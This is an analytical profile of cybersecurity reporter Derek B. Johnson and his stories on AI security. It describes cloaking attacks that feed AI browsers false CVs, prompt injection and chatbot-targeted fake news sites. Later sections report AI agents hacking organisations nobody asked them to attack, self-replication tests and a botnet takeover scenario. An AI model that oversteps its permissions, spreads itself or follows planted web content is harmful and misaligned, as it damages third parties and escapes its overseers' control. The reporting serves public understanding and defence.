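# Derek B. Johnson: a cybersecurity reporter's career and his coverage of AI security

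## Career and beats at FCW, SC Media and CyberScoop

Derek B. Johnson is an American journalist who reports on cybersecurity, elections and the federal government for CyberScoop, a news site in Washington, D.C. He has covered cybersecurity since 2017, first at the trade publication Federal Computer Week (FCW), then at SC Media, and since January 2024 at CyberScoop. In his first years he wrote mostly about how the US government buys, runs and protects its computers. Much of his work is now about AI, including reports on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and OpenAI's Atlas browser. He has also reported on break-ins carried out in 2026 by AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks in several steps. No one had asked the agents to break in.

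### From local news to FCW

Johnson studied print journalism as an undergraduate at Hofstra University in New York and has a master's in public policy from George Mason University in Virginia. Before he covered federal agencies, he was a staff writer for The Gazette in Maryland, where he reported on the small city of Bowie, its council and southern Prince George's County. He also spent four years following state and local government technology as a research analyst at Deltek, which sells software and market research to government contractors. As a freelancer, he wrote for The Washington Post, Inside Higher Ed, Washington Technology and others. Roush (2017) set out most of this history in *Johnson hired as FCW reporter*, published on 19 July 2017 by Talking Biz News, which follows journalists' job changes. Johnson told Roush that he had freelanced for other titles from FCW's publisher and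 liked the fit.

FCW covered government technology for the officials who buy it and the contractors who sell to them. 1105 Media published it when Johnson arrived. GovExec took over around 2021, judging by the National Academy of Public Administration's career history of FCW's editor-in-chief at the time, and the title is now part of Nextgov/FCW. Johnson rose to senior staff writer. His author archive, Nextgov/FCW's *Derek B. Johnson*, lists nineteen of his last stories on staff. They cover elections, foreign hackers, old computers at the IRS, and who was running the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but none are about AI.

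### Four FCW stories from 2020

In September 2020 Johnson reported that replacing equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in rural American telecom networks would cost an estimated $1.84 billion. The figure, published in Nextgov/FCW's *FCC estimates $1.8 billion to replace Huawei, ZTE telecom parts* (2020), came from data that two offices of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had compiled. The FCC had already stopped rural carriers from spending one federal subsidy on new Huawei and ZTE equipment, but this did not remove the equipment they already had. The agency then named 51 firms, from small carriers to Verizon, that could claim money for replacing it.

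Johnson was right to be cautious in presenting the $1.84 billion as what the agency "thinks it will need". By May 2024 the FCC (2024) put the cost at about $4.98 billion, more than two and a half times as much, while Congress had provided $1.9 billion. He was less careful about why carriers had bought the equipment. He stated as fact, without citing a source, that Chinese subsidies helped the two companies underbid American competitors.

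Johnson handled the same suspicion differently in Washington Technology's *OMB's interim supply chain rule targets 'untrustworthy' vendors* (2020), a story of 1 September 2020 reprinted from FCW. In that story, US officials "argue" that ties to foreign governments create a risk of espionage, and the companies deny it. The story covered a new rule from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. Johnson worked from the text of the rule, OMB's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2020), and explained the procedure. An agency, or any outsider whom an interagency council finds credible, can report a supplier. The council checks the information and consults the government's standards institute. It can then recommend exclusion to the Director of National Intelligence or to the Secretary of Homeland Security or Defense,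 who decides whether to bar the company from future contracts. The supplier gets notice and a chance to rebut the claims.

The word "untrustworthy" appears in the headline and the line beneath it, but not in the article. Johnson wrote of companies that "constitute a supply chain security risk", which is drier and closer to the law. Editors often write headlines, so Johnson may not have chosen the stronger word.

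Johnson went beyond the official text by pointing out that the rule did not protect a private company that passes on a tip about a supplier. A working group had concluded that such a company could be sued for defamation or for interfering with a contract if the tip turned out to be wrong. Johnson also reported the opposing concern, that broad immunity might tempt companies to make false accusations against competitors. He had written a separate story on this legal risk shortly before, and the omission would have been easy to miss without that background.

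The next day he reported on two documents about security flaws in government systems, one from OMB and one from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency for cyber defence. In a binding directive, CISA (2020) ordered civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out how outsiders may report a flaw and what the agency will do in return. Johnson's FCW article, *CISA, White House release vulnerability disclosure policies* (2020), mostly lists the terms. Agencies had 30 days to name a security contact for each .gov domain and six months to publish a policy. They had to accept anonymous reports and promise not to pursue legal action against anyone who made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Within two years, every internet-accessible system had to be open to such reports.

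A day earlier Johnson had reported, citing sources, that CISA's directive was nearly finished and waiting for White House approval. The release of both documents confirmed this. His follow-up included less criticism. Everyone he quoted on the policy, two officials and Senator Ron Wyden, supported it, and he quoted nobody from an agency that would have to meet the deadlines. He did report OMB's warning that paying researchers for flaws, as "bug bounty" programmes do, takes money and competence that some agencies may lack.

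The most ambitious of the four is Washington Technology's *Court fight upends $4B DHS software buy* (2020), which first ran in FCW that October. DHS used software from five vendors to manage the finances of its 14 component agencies. It wanted no more than two vendors, and had failed three times to unify the systems. Savantage, a small Maryland supplier, had sued to stop the latest attempt, alleging that DHS had designed the purchase to favour big companies. Johnson drew on both sides' filings. Government lawyers replied that Savantage's product was more than 15 years old and met only a third of one customer's requirements for the new system, and that the firm could still win a contract. Johnson used audits to describe the existing systems, including a Coast Guard system so deficient that the agency needed a waiver to keep it on its network.

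He also cited an April 2019 House hearing at which Chip Fulghum, then a senior DHS official, mentioned monthly meetings with stakeholders. Asked which contractors he meant, Fulghum named Oracle and IBM, and when asked for any others, he replied, "That's it." Johnson wrote that Savantage "can be forgiven for thinking" the purchase favored large companies. This was an opinion in a news story, but a reasonable one given the testimony. The testimony doesn't settle the lawsuit, since an official can meet Oracle every month without writing the requirements around Oracle's product. Johnson left that question to the court, which had heard arguments in September and had not yet ruled.

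### SC Media and the first ChatGPT malware

Johnson moved to SC Media in late 2020 or soon after. His last staff stories for FCW date from autumn 2020, and SC Media says he spent three years there, which fits a start in July 2017. SC Media is a news site published by CyberRisk Alliance for people who manage security at companies and public bodies. Talking Biz News announced that he would focus on technology innovation and threat intelligence, which is research into who is attacking whom and how. One SC Media author page, *Derek Johnson*, lists him as senior reporter, and another, *Derek B. Johnson*, lists him as senior editor and reporter. The second title is probably the later one, since that page mentions three years at SC Media.

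Johnson wrote his first AI stories during this period. In January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's public release, he wrote *Cybercriminals are already using ChatGPT to own you* for SC Media ("own" is hacker slang for taking control of someone's machine). The story covers a report by the security company Check Point, whose researchers had been reading criminal forums. Johnson described what the forum users had done and interviewed Sergey Shykevich, a threat intelligence manager at the company.

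One user had fed ChatGPT public write-ups of known malware and got back a program that finds and steals files. Check Point's researchers tried it and found that it was basic but worked. Another user, who posted as USDoD, had produced a script that encrypts and decrypts files and called it the first script they had ever written. The script was harmless, but with small changes it could have locked an entire computer, as ransomware does. A third had built a cryptocurrency payment tool for an illegal marketplace and offered it to people who did not want to learn programming. Shykevich had expected all this to happen later. He told Johnson that the skill needed to become a cybercriminal was now "extremely low".

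Johnson's summary slightly overstates the evidence. He wrote, attributing the claim to the company, that the forums were "already awash" in real-world examples. Check Point Research's *OpwnAI Cybercriminals Starting to Use ChatGPT* refers to "first instances", and Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) counted three. Shykevich may have told him of more. Further down, Johnson added a caution missing from the headline, that the tools were rather basic and there was little evidence so far that skilled attackers had much use for them. His reasoning on that last point is weak. He inferred it because some of the users were beginners, but beginners' success with a tool is no evidence that experts have no use for it, and the man with the file stealer had shown technical ability before.

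Shykevich said that OpenAI had added new controls within an hour of Check Point's publication. Anyone could keep testing those controls, though, and Johnson noted that creative wording got past many of them. Shykevich proposed that OpenAI block users after a certain number of attempts, or put a digital signature on output so that investigators could trace malware back to an account. Johnson described the contest between OpenAI and the forums as a "cat and mouse game". He returned to that idea a year later in a longer piece about fake video and audio.

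### *The imitation game*

That piece, Nextgov/FCW's *The imitation game*, ran in the magazine's January/February 2024 issue. It is in his FCW archive, but he wrote it as a guest, and a note at the end lists CyberScoop as his new employer. It covers deepfakes, which are synthetic video, images or audio passed off as recordings of real people. Johnson concluded that no one could reliably detect them.

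He began with the harm done by voice cloning, reporting that experts had told Congress a few minutes of recorded speech were enough to copy a voice. Senator Amy Klobuchar described a call to the spouse of one of her staff, in which fraudsters imitated the panicked voice of the couple's son, who was serving overseas in the military. The parent realized the call was fake, but Klobuchar wondered whether a grandparent would have. Johnson also included a case from only days earlier. On 22 January, the day before New Hampshire's presidential primary, the state's attorney general reported complaints about an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, which told voters to save their vote for November.

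Representative Ted Lieu told Johnson that it would be very difficult to pass a law reaching someone who makes deepfakes in a basement and puts them in an app. Some members of Congress also thought that the First Amendment limited what agencies could do. Lieu called for stricter moderation by social media companies, limits on political actors, and a more sceptical public. Senator Todd Young was more hopeful that Congress could agree on some role for government. Because the law offered little help, most of the article is about three technical fixes.

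Watermarking embeds a marker in a generator's output so that others can recognise it later. It works only for generators whose makers choose to adopt it, and a fraudster will use one without it. Provenance standards attach a history to the file. A coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC was developing one that would record who created an image, when, and whether anyone had altered it since. Detection looks for signs of forgery in the finished clip. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, had spent more than $100 million on two detection projects. The first, Semantic Forensics, can model how a particular public figure moves and speaks, including how they tilt their head, and mark the points on the face where a suspect video differs from the model. The second aims to work out from a fake which software made it.

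Johnson supports his case against relying on deepfake detection with one set of figures and one argument. The figures come from a contest that Facebook launched in 2019, with more than 2,000 participants. The best entries were right 82% of the time on videos that Facebook had supplied for training, but only 65% on new ones. That is poor, since guessing would score 50% on an even mix of real and fake clips. The contest was also more than four years old when he cited it, so it can't show how well the detectors of 2024 worked. His argument has lasted better. Detectors use the same kind of machine learning as the generators, so a forger can study a detector and train against it, and detectors have to keep improving. Nina Amla of the National Science Foundation, which funds such research, made a similar point to him.

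In one passage that doesn't quite fit with the rest, Johnson wrote that none of these tools could establish for certain whether a piece of media had been manipulated, and that they could give only a probability. That is right for detectors, but a few paragraphs earlier he had credited the provenance standard with "hard answers" about a file's history. Both can be true, because the standard can establish the history of a file that carries a provenance record but can't help with the millions that carry none. Johnson didn't draw this distinction, so a reader could conclude that the coalition's standard also gives only probabilities.

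### The beat at CyberScoop

CyberScoop had hired Johnson by 8 January 2024, when Roush (2024) announced the move in *CyberScoop News hires Johnson as a reporter*. The site belongs to Scoop News Group, a Washington publisher of technology news, and its readers are mainly government security officials and their counterparts in industry. His CyberScoop staff biography, *Derek B. Johnson*, lists his beat as cybersecurity, elections and the federal government. CyberScoop describes his earlier coverage as "award-winning", as SC Media did, but neither names an award.

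AI now comes up in all three parts of that beat. In early December 2026, three of his four newest CyberScoop headlines were about AI. They covered House Democrats' plans for AI regulation, lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon over child sexual abuse material created with the chatbot Grok, and a six-week delay by the AI company Anthropic to deal with the security of its latest frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time). The fourth was about Democratic opposition to the nominee for director of CISA, the agency whose directives he was reporting on in 2020.

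Elections are the part of Johnson's beat where much of his coverage still doesn't involve AI. At FCW, he covered the slow work on federal standards for voting machines. For CyberScoop, he has reported on voting groups that asked a court to halt the Trump administration's overhaul of SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration and citizenship status. The overhaul let states run their voter rolls through the system in bulk. Opponents fear that old or mistaken records will lead states to remove eligible citizens from the rolls. Johnson has also covered a Democratic bill to stop mass purges of that kind.

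## AI products as security risks: DeepSeek, the Atlas browser and election chatbots

### DeepSeek

Johnson first covered DeepSeek in January 2025, when the Chinese company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" for its trouble registering new users. DeepSeek had just shaken its American rivals with a cheap model that matched theirs, and a rush of new users can also overload a sign-up page.

On 19 October 2026, Johnson reported in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) that the department had barred civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and told them to remove any they already had. DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives it authority over such decisions for civilian agencies. Johnson had explained the law's exclusion procedure at FCW in 2020. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law grew out of a 2017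 directive against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts reports in *First order issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) that the government issued its first order under the law only in 2025, so the DeepSeek ban is an early use of it.

The ban is broader than Johnson's story suggests. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a clause in the official notice that appears in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) but not in his article. This part may be the hardest to carry out because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Anyone can download the trained model and build a product on it, so an agency may not know what is inside software it bought. Udinmwen (2026) pointed to this tracking problem in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate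 DeepSeek from their systems* and noted that the ban doesn't cover private computers or personal use. The order also exempts civilian agencies' national security systems.

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave several reasons for the ban, and Johnson separated those specific to a Chinese company from those that could also apply to American AI models. Mullin wrote that DeepSeek stores data in China, where security laws give the government wide power to obtain it from companies. He added that officials might type sensitive material into the chatbot, and that China could combine it with public data to learn about Americans or government programmes. Johnson pointed out that every other major model also takes in prompts and returns answers. By Mullin's reasoning, then, prompts to DeepSeek are a special risk because they go to China.

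That reasoning fits DeepSeek's own app and website, but it fits less well when an agency runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers, because such a copy need not send anything to China. Johnson mentioned that the model is open-weight and that the versions DeepSeek hosts itself are the ones that collect personal information, but he didn't connect the two points. A ban on local copies needs another justification, such as malware. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, listed malware among the department's concerns. The subheading of Johnson's article also mentions it, but Johnson didn't explain the risk.

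He also noted that American AI companies and the US government had accused DeepSeek of "distilling" American models, which means training its own models on their output. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Alibaba have faced similar accusations, but the order names only DeepSeek. The accusation concerns copying, which would not by itself endanger an agency's network, and Johnson included it as background rather than as a reason for the ban.

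The ban was in force well before a Federal Register notice made it public on 20 October, so the words "to ban" in Johnson's headline are misleading. Johnson dated Mullin's letter to 26 June and inferred that the ban had been in place for months, while Bot Mutiny gives 24 July as the release date printed on the order. The ban was still in force as of late October. An agency that wants an exception must apply 60 days ahead and give a "compelling justification", for instance that it could not otherwise carry out a critical part of its mission. Mullin also encouraged, but did not require, agencies to watch their network traffic for signs of compromise until they had removed the software.

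Few federal employees may notice the change. Some agencies, including the Department of Commerce, had already blocked DeepSeek. The Department of Agriculture told reporters that its staff had tried to open DeepSeek only once since January, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. The order replaces separate agency decisions with one rule, and it covers products built on DeepSeek that a block on the company's website would miss.

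### The Atlas browser and cloaking

A year before the DeepSeek ban, Johnson reported on a risk that comes from the web pages an AI product reads and has little to do with who made it. In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Such browsers can act for their users, for example by shopping or comparing job applicants. On 28 October, Johnson reported in *OpenAI's Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content* (2025) that researchers at SPLX, a company that sells AI security, had found an easy way to feed these browsers false information. SPLX had given the results exclusively to CyberScoop.

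The method is cloaking, which means showing one version of a web page to people and another to automated visitors. When a browser or an AI crawler requests a page, it sends a short piece of text, the user-agent header, that identifies the software. A website's owner can set the server to check that text and send a different page to any visitor that looks like an AI crawler. The owner doesn't need to break into anything, and the person using the AI never sees the page sent to the crawler.

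SPLX first tried this with an invented product designer called Zerphina Quortane. People who visited her website saw an ordinary professional biography, while the crawlers used by Atlas, ChatGPT and the AI search company Perplexity received a page full of negative remarks about her. To test whether cloaking could change a hiring decision, SPLX then wrote a job advertisement with set criteria and invented five candidates, each with a realistic CV on a separate page. "Natalie Carter" had the weakest qualifications on the page that people could see, and the AI models gave her the lowest score. When SPLX had her website send AI crawlers a page with grander job titles and achievements, the models scored her ten points above the next candidate.

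Carter would probably have scored just as well by lying on an ordinary page, but with cloaking, a recruiter who checks the page finds an honest CV. Ivan Vlahov, an engineer at SPLX, told Johnson that a user who noticed the mismatch might take it for a hallucination, meaning something the AI model made up. The user would then have no reason to suspect the website.

The test was small, with one job and five invented people, so it can't show how often anyone does this in practice. SPLX also has a commercial interest in the result, and Johnson quoted no outside expert on the test. He sent questions to OpenAI but published the same day, before it had replied. SPLX said OpenAI hadn't answered its earlier messages about similar research. The basic claim is plausible, though, because website owners have long used similar tricks on search engines. Vlahov said that Google removes pages that do this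 from its results, and he urged OpenAI to start checking pages and banning offenders. Johnson also reported Vlahov's claim that OpenAI's terms did not forbid the practice.

The article also reports two findings by LayerX, another security company, about more conventional security flaws. LayerX said that an attacker could exploit a user's ChatGPT login to plant hidden instructions in the chatbot's memory and, in some cases, run code. Johnson added that the user must already be logged in and must click a malicious link. Most regular ChatGPT users stay logged in, so the first condition excludes few people, but the second requires the attacker to fool someone. Johnson was less critical of the other finding. He quoted LayerX's chief executive as saying that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable" to phishing than users of Chrome or Edge, without explaining how the company had measured this.

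In the other finding, Pete Johnson, chief technology officer at the database company MongoDB, discovered that Atlas had stored his login tokens unencrypted in a file that any program on his computer could read. These tokens give software access to an account without a password. He called himself "hardly a security expert", but a specialist at MongoDB checked his work. Some other users found the same flaw, while others found their tokens encrypted.

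The article ends with a survey by the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, which questioned 850 senior business leaders around the world and analysed 100 annual reports. Only 17.5% of the American leaders said their company had an AI governance programme, against 24% worldwide. A quarter of US businesses stopped employees from using unauthorised AI tools. These figures support Johnson's statement that US companies lag behind, but the gap is modest, and about three-quarters of companies worldwide had no programme. BSI also sells standards and certification, so it benefits when companies worry about governance. The subheading mentions fears among "standards bodies" that US businesses are "sleepwalking" into a crisis, but the article names only one such body. The survey has little to do with Atlas; at most, it suggests many companies would have no policy in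 place when an employee installed a similar browser.

OpenAI has since discussed a related attack called prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page, document or email so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. In December, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI thought the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained an AI attacker to look for such weaknesses in simulation, adjusting its approach after each attempt. OpenAI said this attacker had found strategies its human testers had missed. Atlas also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's passwords, and a watch mode, in which users must confirm sensitive actions such as payments. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, doubted that these measures would be enough until AI browsers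 had clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow.

None of this deals with cloaking. Prompt injection hides instructions to the agent in a page, and a defence can try to detect and block them. Carter's page contained only false facts about her, presented as they would be on an ordinary CV. Watch mode would not have helped the recruiter either, because reading a CV and ranking candidates aren't sensitive actions like making a payment. One possible check is to fetch each page twice, once as an AI crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results.

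### Fake local news for chatbots

A year after the Atlas story, Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reported on research by VisionHeight, an Israeli company that investigates online threats. It had found networks of sites posing as local news outlets, with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". Unlike cloaked pages, these sites were visible to anyone, though few people would want to read them. VisionHeight counted 37 websites in six states in its own blog post, and its co-founder Nitsan Daniel told Johnson that the company had since found 460 pages across at least 14 states. The number of states had more than doubled, but the 460 can't be compared with the 37 because a website can hold many pages.

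Each state usually had five or six sites, which made each other look credible by citing one another. In at least seven states they covered races for the US House, and elsewhere judges, secretaries of state and local offices. Sentences calling a candidate "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about housing or taxes appeared hundreds of times, with only the issue changed. Whoever ran the sites had set them to allow crawlers from the big American AI companies, whereas many news organisations block AI crawlers.

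This is good evidence that someone wrote the pages for machines. No human reader needs the same sentence hundreds of times, but it may match the question a voter types into a chatbot. Writing for chatbots is not in itself deceptive. Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature, openly put questions and answers about himself on his campaign website under his own name. Chatbots then gave fuller answers about him, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). The sites VisionHeight found presented themselves as news and hid who ran them, which makes this an influence campaign, an organised effort to shift opinion while concealing who is behind it. VisionHeight did not say who ran the sites.

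The subheading of Johnson's article describes the content as designed to "train" chatbots to favour candidates, and he used the word more loosely in the article itself. The process he then described is search. When someone asks a question, the chatbot looks for web pages and builds its answer from what it finds. The model doesn't change, so the influence lasts only as long as the search keeps finding the page. A company could end it by dropping the sites from its results. Text in a model's training data would be much harder to remove, but nothing VisionHeight told Johnson showed that the content had entered any model's training data.

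Johnson's evidence that the campaign reached chatbots was weak. Daniel said that Perplexity had cited one of the sites, Tarheel State Report, as its first source for an answer. One answer from one product doesn't support Johnson's opening suggestion that AI systems are often "more useful marks" than people for influence campaigns. He had just written that social media campaigns mostly get little or no traction with Americans, and he offered no evidence that this campaign had done better.

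Two weeks later, the public broadcaster NPR published stronger evidence. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. The top of the answer described the Democrat Sean McCann as having the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon belonged to VisionHeight's group of 37 sites, which mostly promoted Democrats. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate whom the sites promoted, said she did not know who ran them. Huo reported that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which suggests that a search company can keep them out.

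Other reporting makes it more plausible that an obscure site could sway many chatbot answers. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes tests by The Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited a small voter guide, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The guide's founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, runs it openly and built it largely with AI, hoping that chatbots would use it. His success shows that a new site can get many chatbot citations by giving direct answers about races that few newspapers cover.

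The fake news sites got into some chatbot answers, and in the Michigan case ChatGPT put a site's favoured candidate first. Huo did not compare this with the answer ChatGPT would have given without the Beacon, so it is unclear how much the site affected the answer. Neither Huo nor Johnson gave evidence that the sites had changed anyone's vote. Daniel's main worry was that others, foreign or domestic, could easily copy the method.

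## Can hacking by AI agents be contained? The experts and critics he quotes

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Its CEO, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that the incident was "very weird and unprecedented" (*CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three organisations during security tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and the earliest dated from April. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic did not name the organisations, two of which had noticed nothing until it told them. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, and by late September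 Google had made a similar disclosure, according to Tucker (2026) in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*.

There may be more cases. Investigators have attributed a May attack on RubyGems, a public store of code for programmers, to OpenAI's agents. RubyGems had not confirmed this by mid-September, according to a Chinese commentary (字母榜, *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？*, 2026). Later that month, Duprey wrote on an investment site that OpenAI was notifying dozens of organisations about incidents involving its agents (*Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet'*, 2026). Rowe reported that OpenAI had said in July that it expected such attacks to become more common (*OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, 2026).

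By September people were arguing about what these "agentic hacks" meant for the future. On 17 September Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported that a growing number of security professionals thought AI posed real threats but rejected the predictions of doom. He himself wrote that most of the public's concerns were "either technically impossible" or largely controllable with established security methods. That claim is much stronger than the headline's, which hardly anyone in the dispute would deny. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose warning the article criticises, thinks the size of the risk depends on what companies and governments do.

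### From hacking to control of everything

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, told Johnson that the break-ins were worth taking seriously, but he objected to people using them as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He summarized those arguments as going from AI hacking everything, to AI controlling everything, to AI killing everyone, and called this "magical thinking".

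He is right that each step needs its own argument. An intruder who gets into a hospital's email doesn't automatically control its ventilators, let alone those of other hospitals. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify makes a related point: the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies that it is hard to picture anyone taking over all of it.

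But an attack could do enormous damage without getting that far. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to affect the whole world. Guerrero-Saade's objection is a good answer to predictions of extinction, but it doesn't rule out that kind of attack. Johnson blurred the difference by listing attacks on critical infrastructure in the same sentence as AI "wiping out humanity". Human hackers have already attacked power grids and pipelines, so it is much easier to believe that AI agents could do the same than that they could cause extinction.

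### The hardware a model needs

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model after its release because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Johnson contrasted this claim with a social media post by Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Tait wrote that the leading companies' models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers", which exist almost only in data centres. He saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run in the wild.

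Tait is right about ordinary computers. A machine running a model has to hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, in fast memory and do arithmetic with them for every word the model produces. The largest models need many expensive chips working together, so thousands of hijacked home computers would be poorly suited to running them. But "zero chance" is too strong, because a copied model could in principle run in one of the many data centres that companies own. The owner would have a good chance of noticing unknown work on its expensive chips, which makes such an escape difficult.

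His argument also concerns only the most capable models. Less than four weeks later, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, published tests of much smaller models in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. These models had 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size). They could already do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves to another machine, but they made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. Larger models, starting with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match them by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

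The hardware was cheap internet-connected equipment such as television boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on eight of the nine types tested. In a study covered in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, another group of researchers reported that AI systems had become much better at copying themselves from start to finish over the past year, though outside experts thought it too soon to panic.

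Zhou and Freeman expected the number of copies to take days to double, which gives some reason for calm. Mirai, a conventional malicious program that spread through cameras and routers in 2016, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day, according to 字母榜. An AI model that started on one device and doubled its copies every three days would need about seven weeks to reach that number. Defenders would have more time to respond, provided they noticed it spreading.

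In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a Reuters story, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Reuters that it was reasonable to consider AI spreading by itself, but that nobody knew how likely it was. The tests used a simplified network, and the estimate for the end of the year depends on a past trend continuing. The tests also provide little evidence about Coxon's claim, which was about frontier models, since a small model that copied itself would be far less capable. Still, they are a good reason not to apply Tait's argument to every model.

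### Amodei's botnet warning

Martin had already criticised Anthropic in September over its chief executive's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for AI companies to slow down for two reasons. First, AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that more capable agents with the same bad tendencies could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

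Martin replied in his newsletter that this was "not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break into so many systems, or how the botnet would survive and escape law enforcement. Sabin also noted the lack of detail, and added that OpenAI's agents had been taking part in a hacking test with some of their safeguards turned off. An attack under those conditions is weaker evidence about publicly available models.

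Martin's criticism is a good reason to doubt Amodei's dates, but it doesn't show that such a botnet is impossible. His second and third questions have also since been partly answered. Zhou and Freeman argued that a model spreading from device to device would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to shut off. Police have had success against conventional botnets. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted together against four that had infected more than 3 million devices in total, according to 字母榜. But people ran those botnets and sold access to them, so the police had someone to pursue, whereas a model copying itself might have no operator.

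The cost of computing is another difficulty for Amodei's warning. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that a company selling access to its model can watch for suspicious activity and cut it off. Attackers can avoid this by downloading an open model, but then they have to pay for the computing power themselves. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". That limit would no longer apply if hijacked devices did the computing, as Zhou and Freeman propose. Nobody has shown this working on the open internet, and the step from a test network to "the entire internet" is the least supported part of Amodei's warning.

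Amodei also has a commercial interest in how people respond to his warning. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a claim that is easier for the leading company to make. His warning could still be true, but his interest makes outside evidence more important.

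### Ordinary security controls

Matt Hartman, a former senior cybersecurity official at CISA who now works for Merlin Group, made the most practical argument. He told Johnson that companies could monitor their agents, limit their permissions, look for unusual behaviour and build in stronger safeguards. He said these controls would somewhat reduce the agents' capability and speed, but that such trade-offs were familiar in cybersecurity and it was wrong to accept harmful AI behaviour as unmanageable.

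The Anthropic incidents partly support him. Anthropic's models got into the three organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, as Chan reported, and stronger passwords are an ordinary security measure. But Anthropic discovered the earliest break-in only about three months later, when it went looking. A company can have the right controls available and not use them, and a company in a race has a reason to put off anything that slows it down. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, until recently Meta's technical lead for AI security, described a "grad student lab" security culture at companies hurrying to release models.

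OpenAI provided an example of the trade-off three days after Johnson's article. On 20 September, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Hartman can fairly point to these changes as proof that companies can tighten their controls. But the incident came two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, so OpenAI's first round of precautions had not been enough.

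### The risks in Anthropic's share-offering filing

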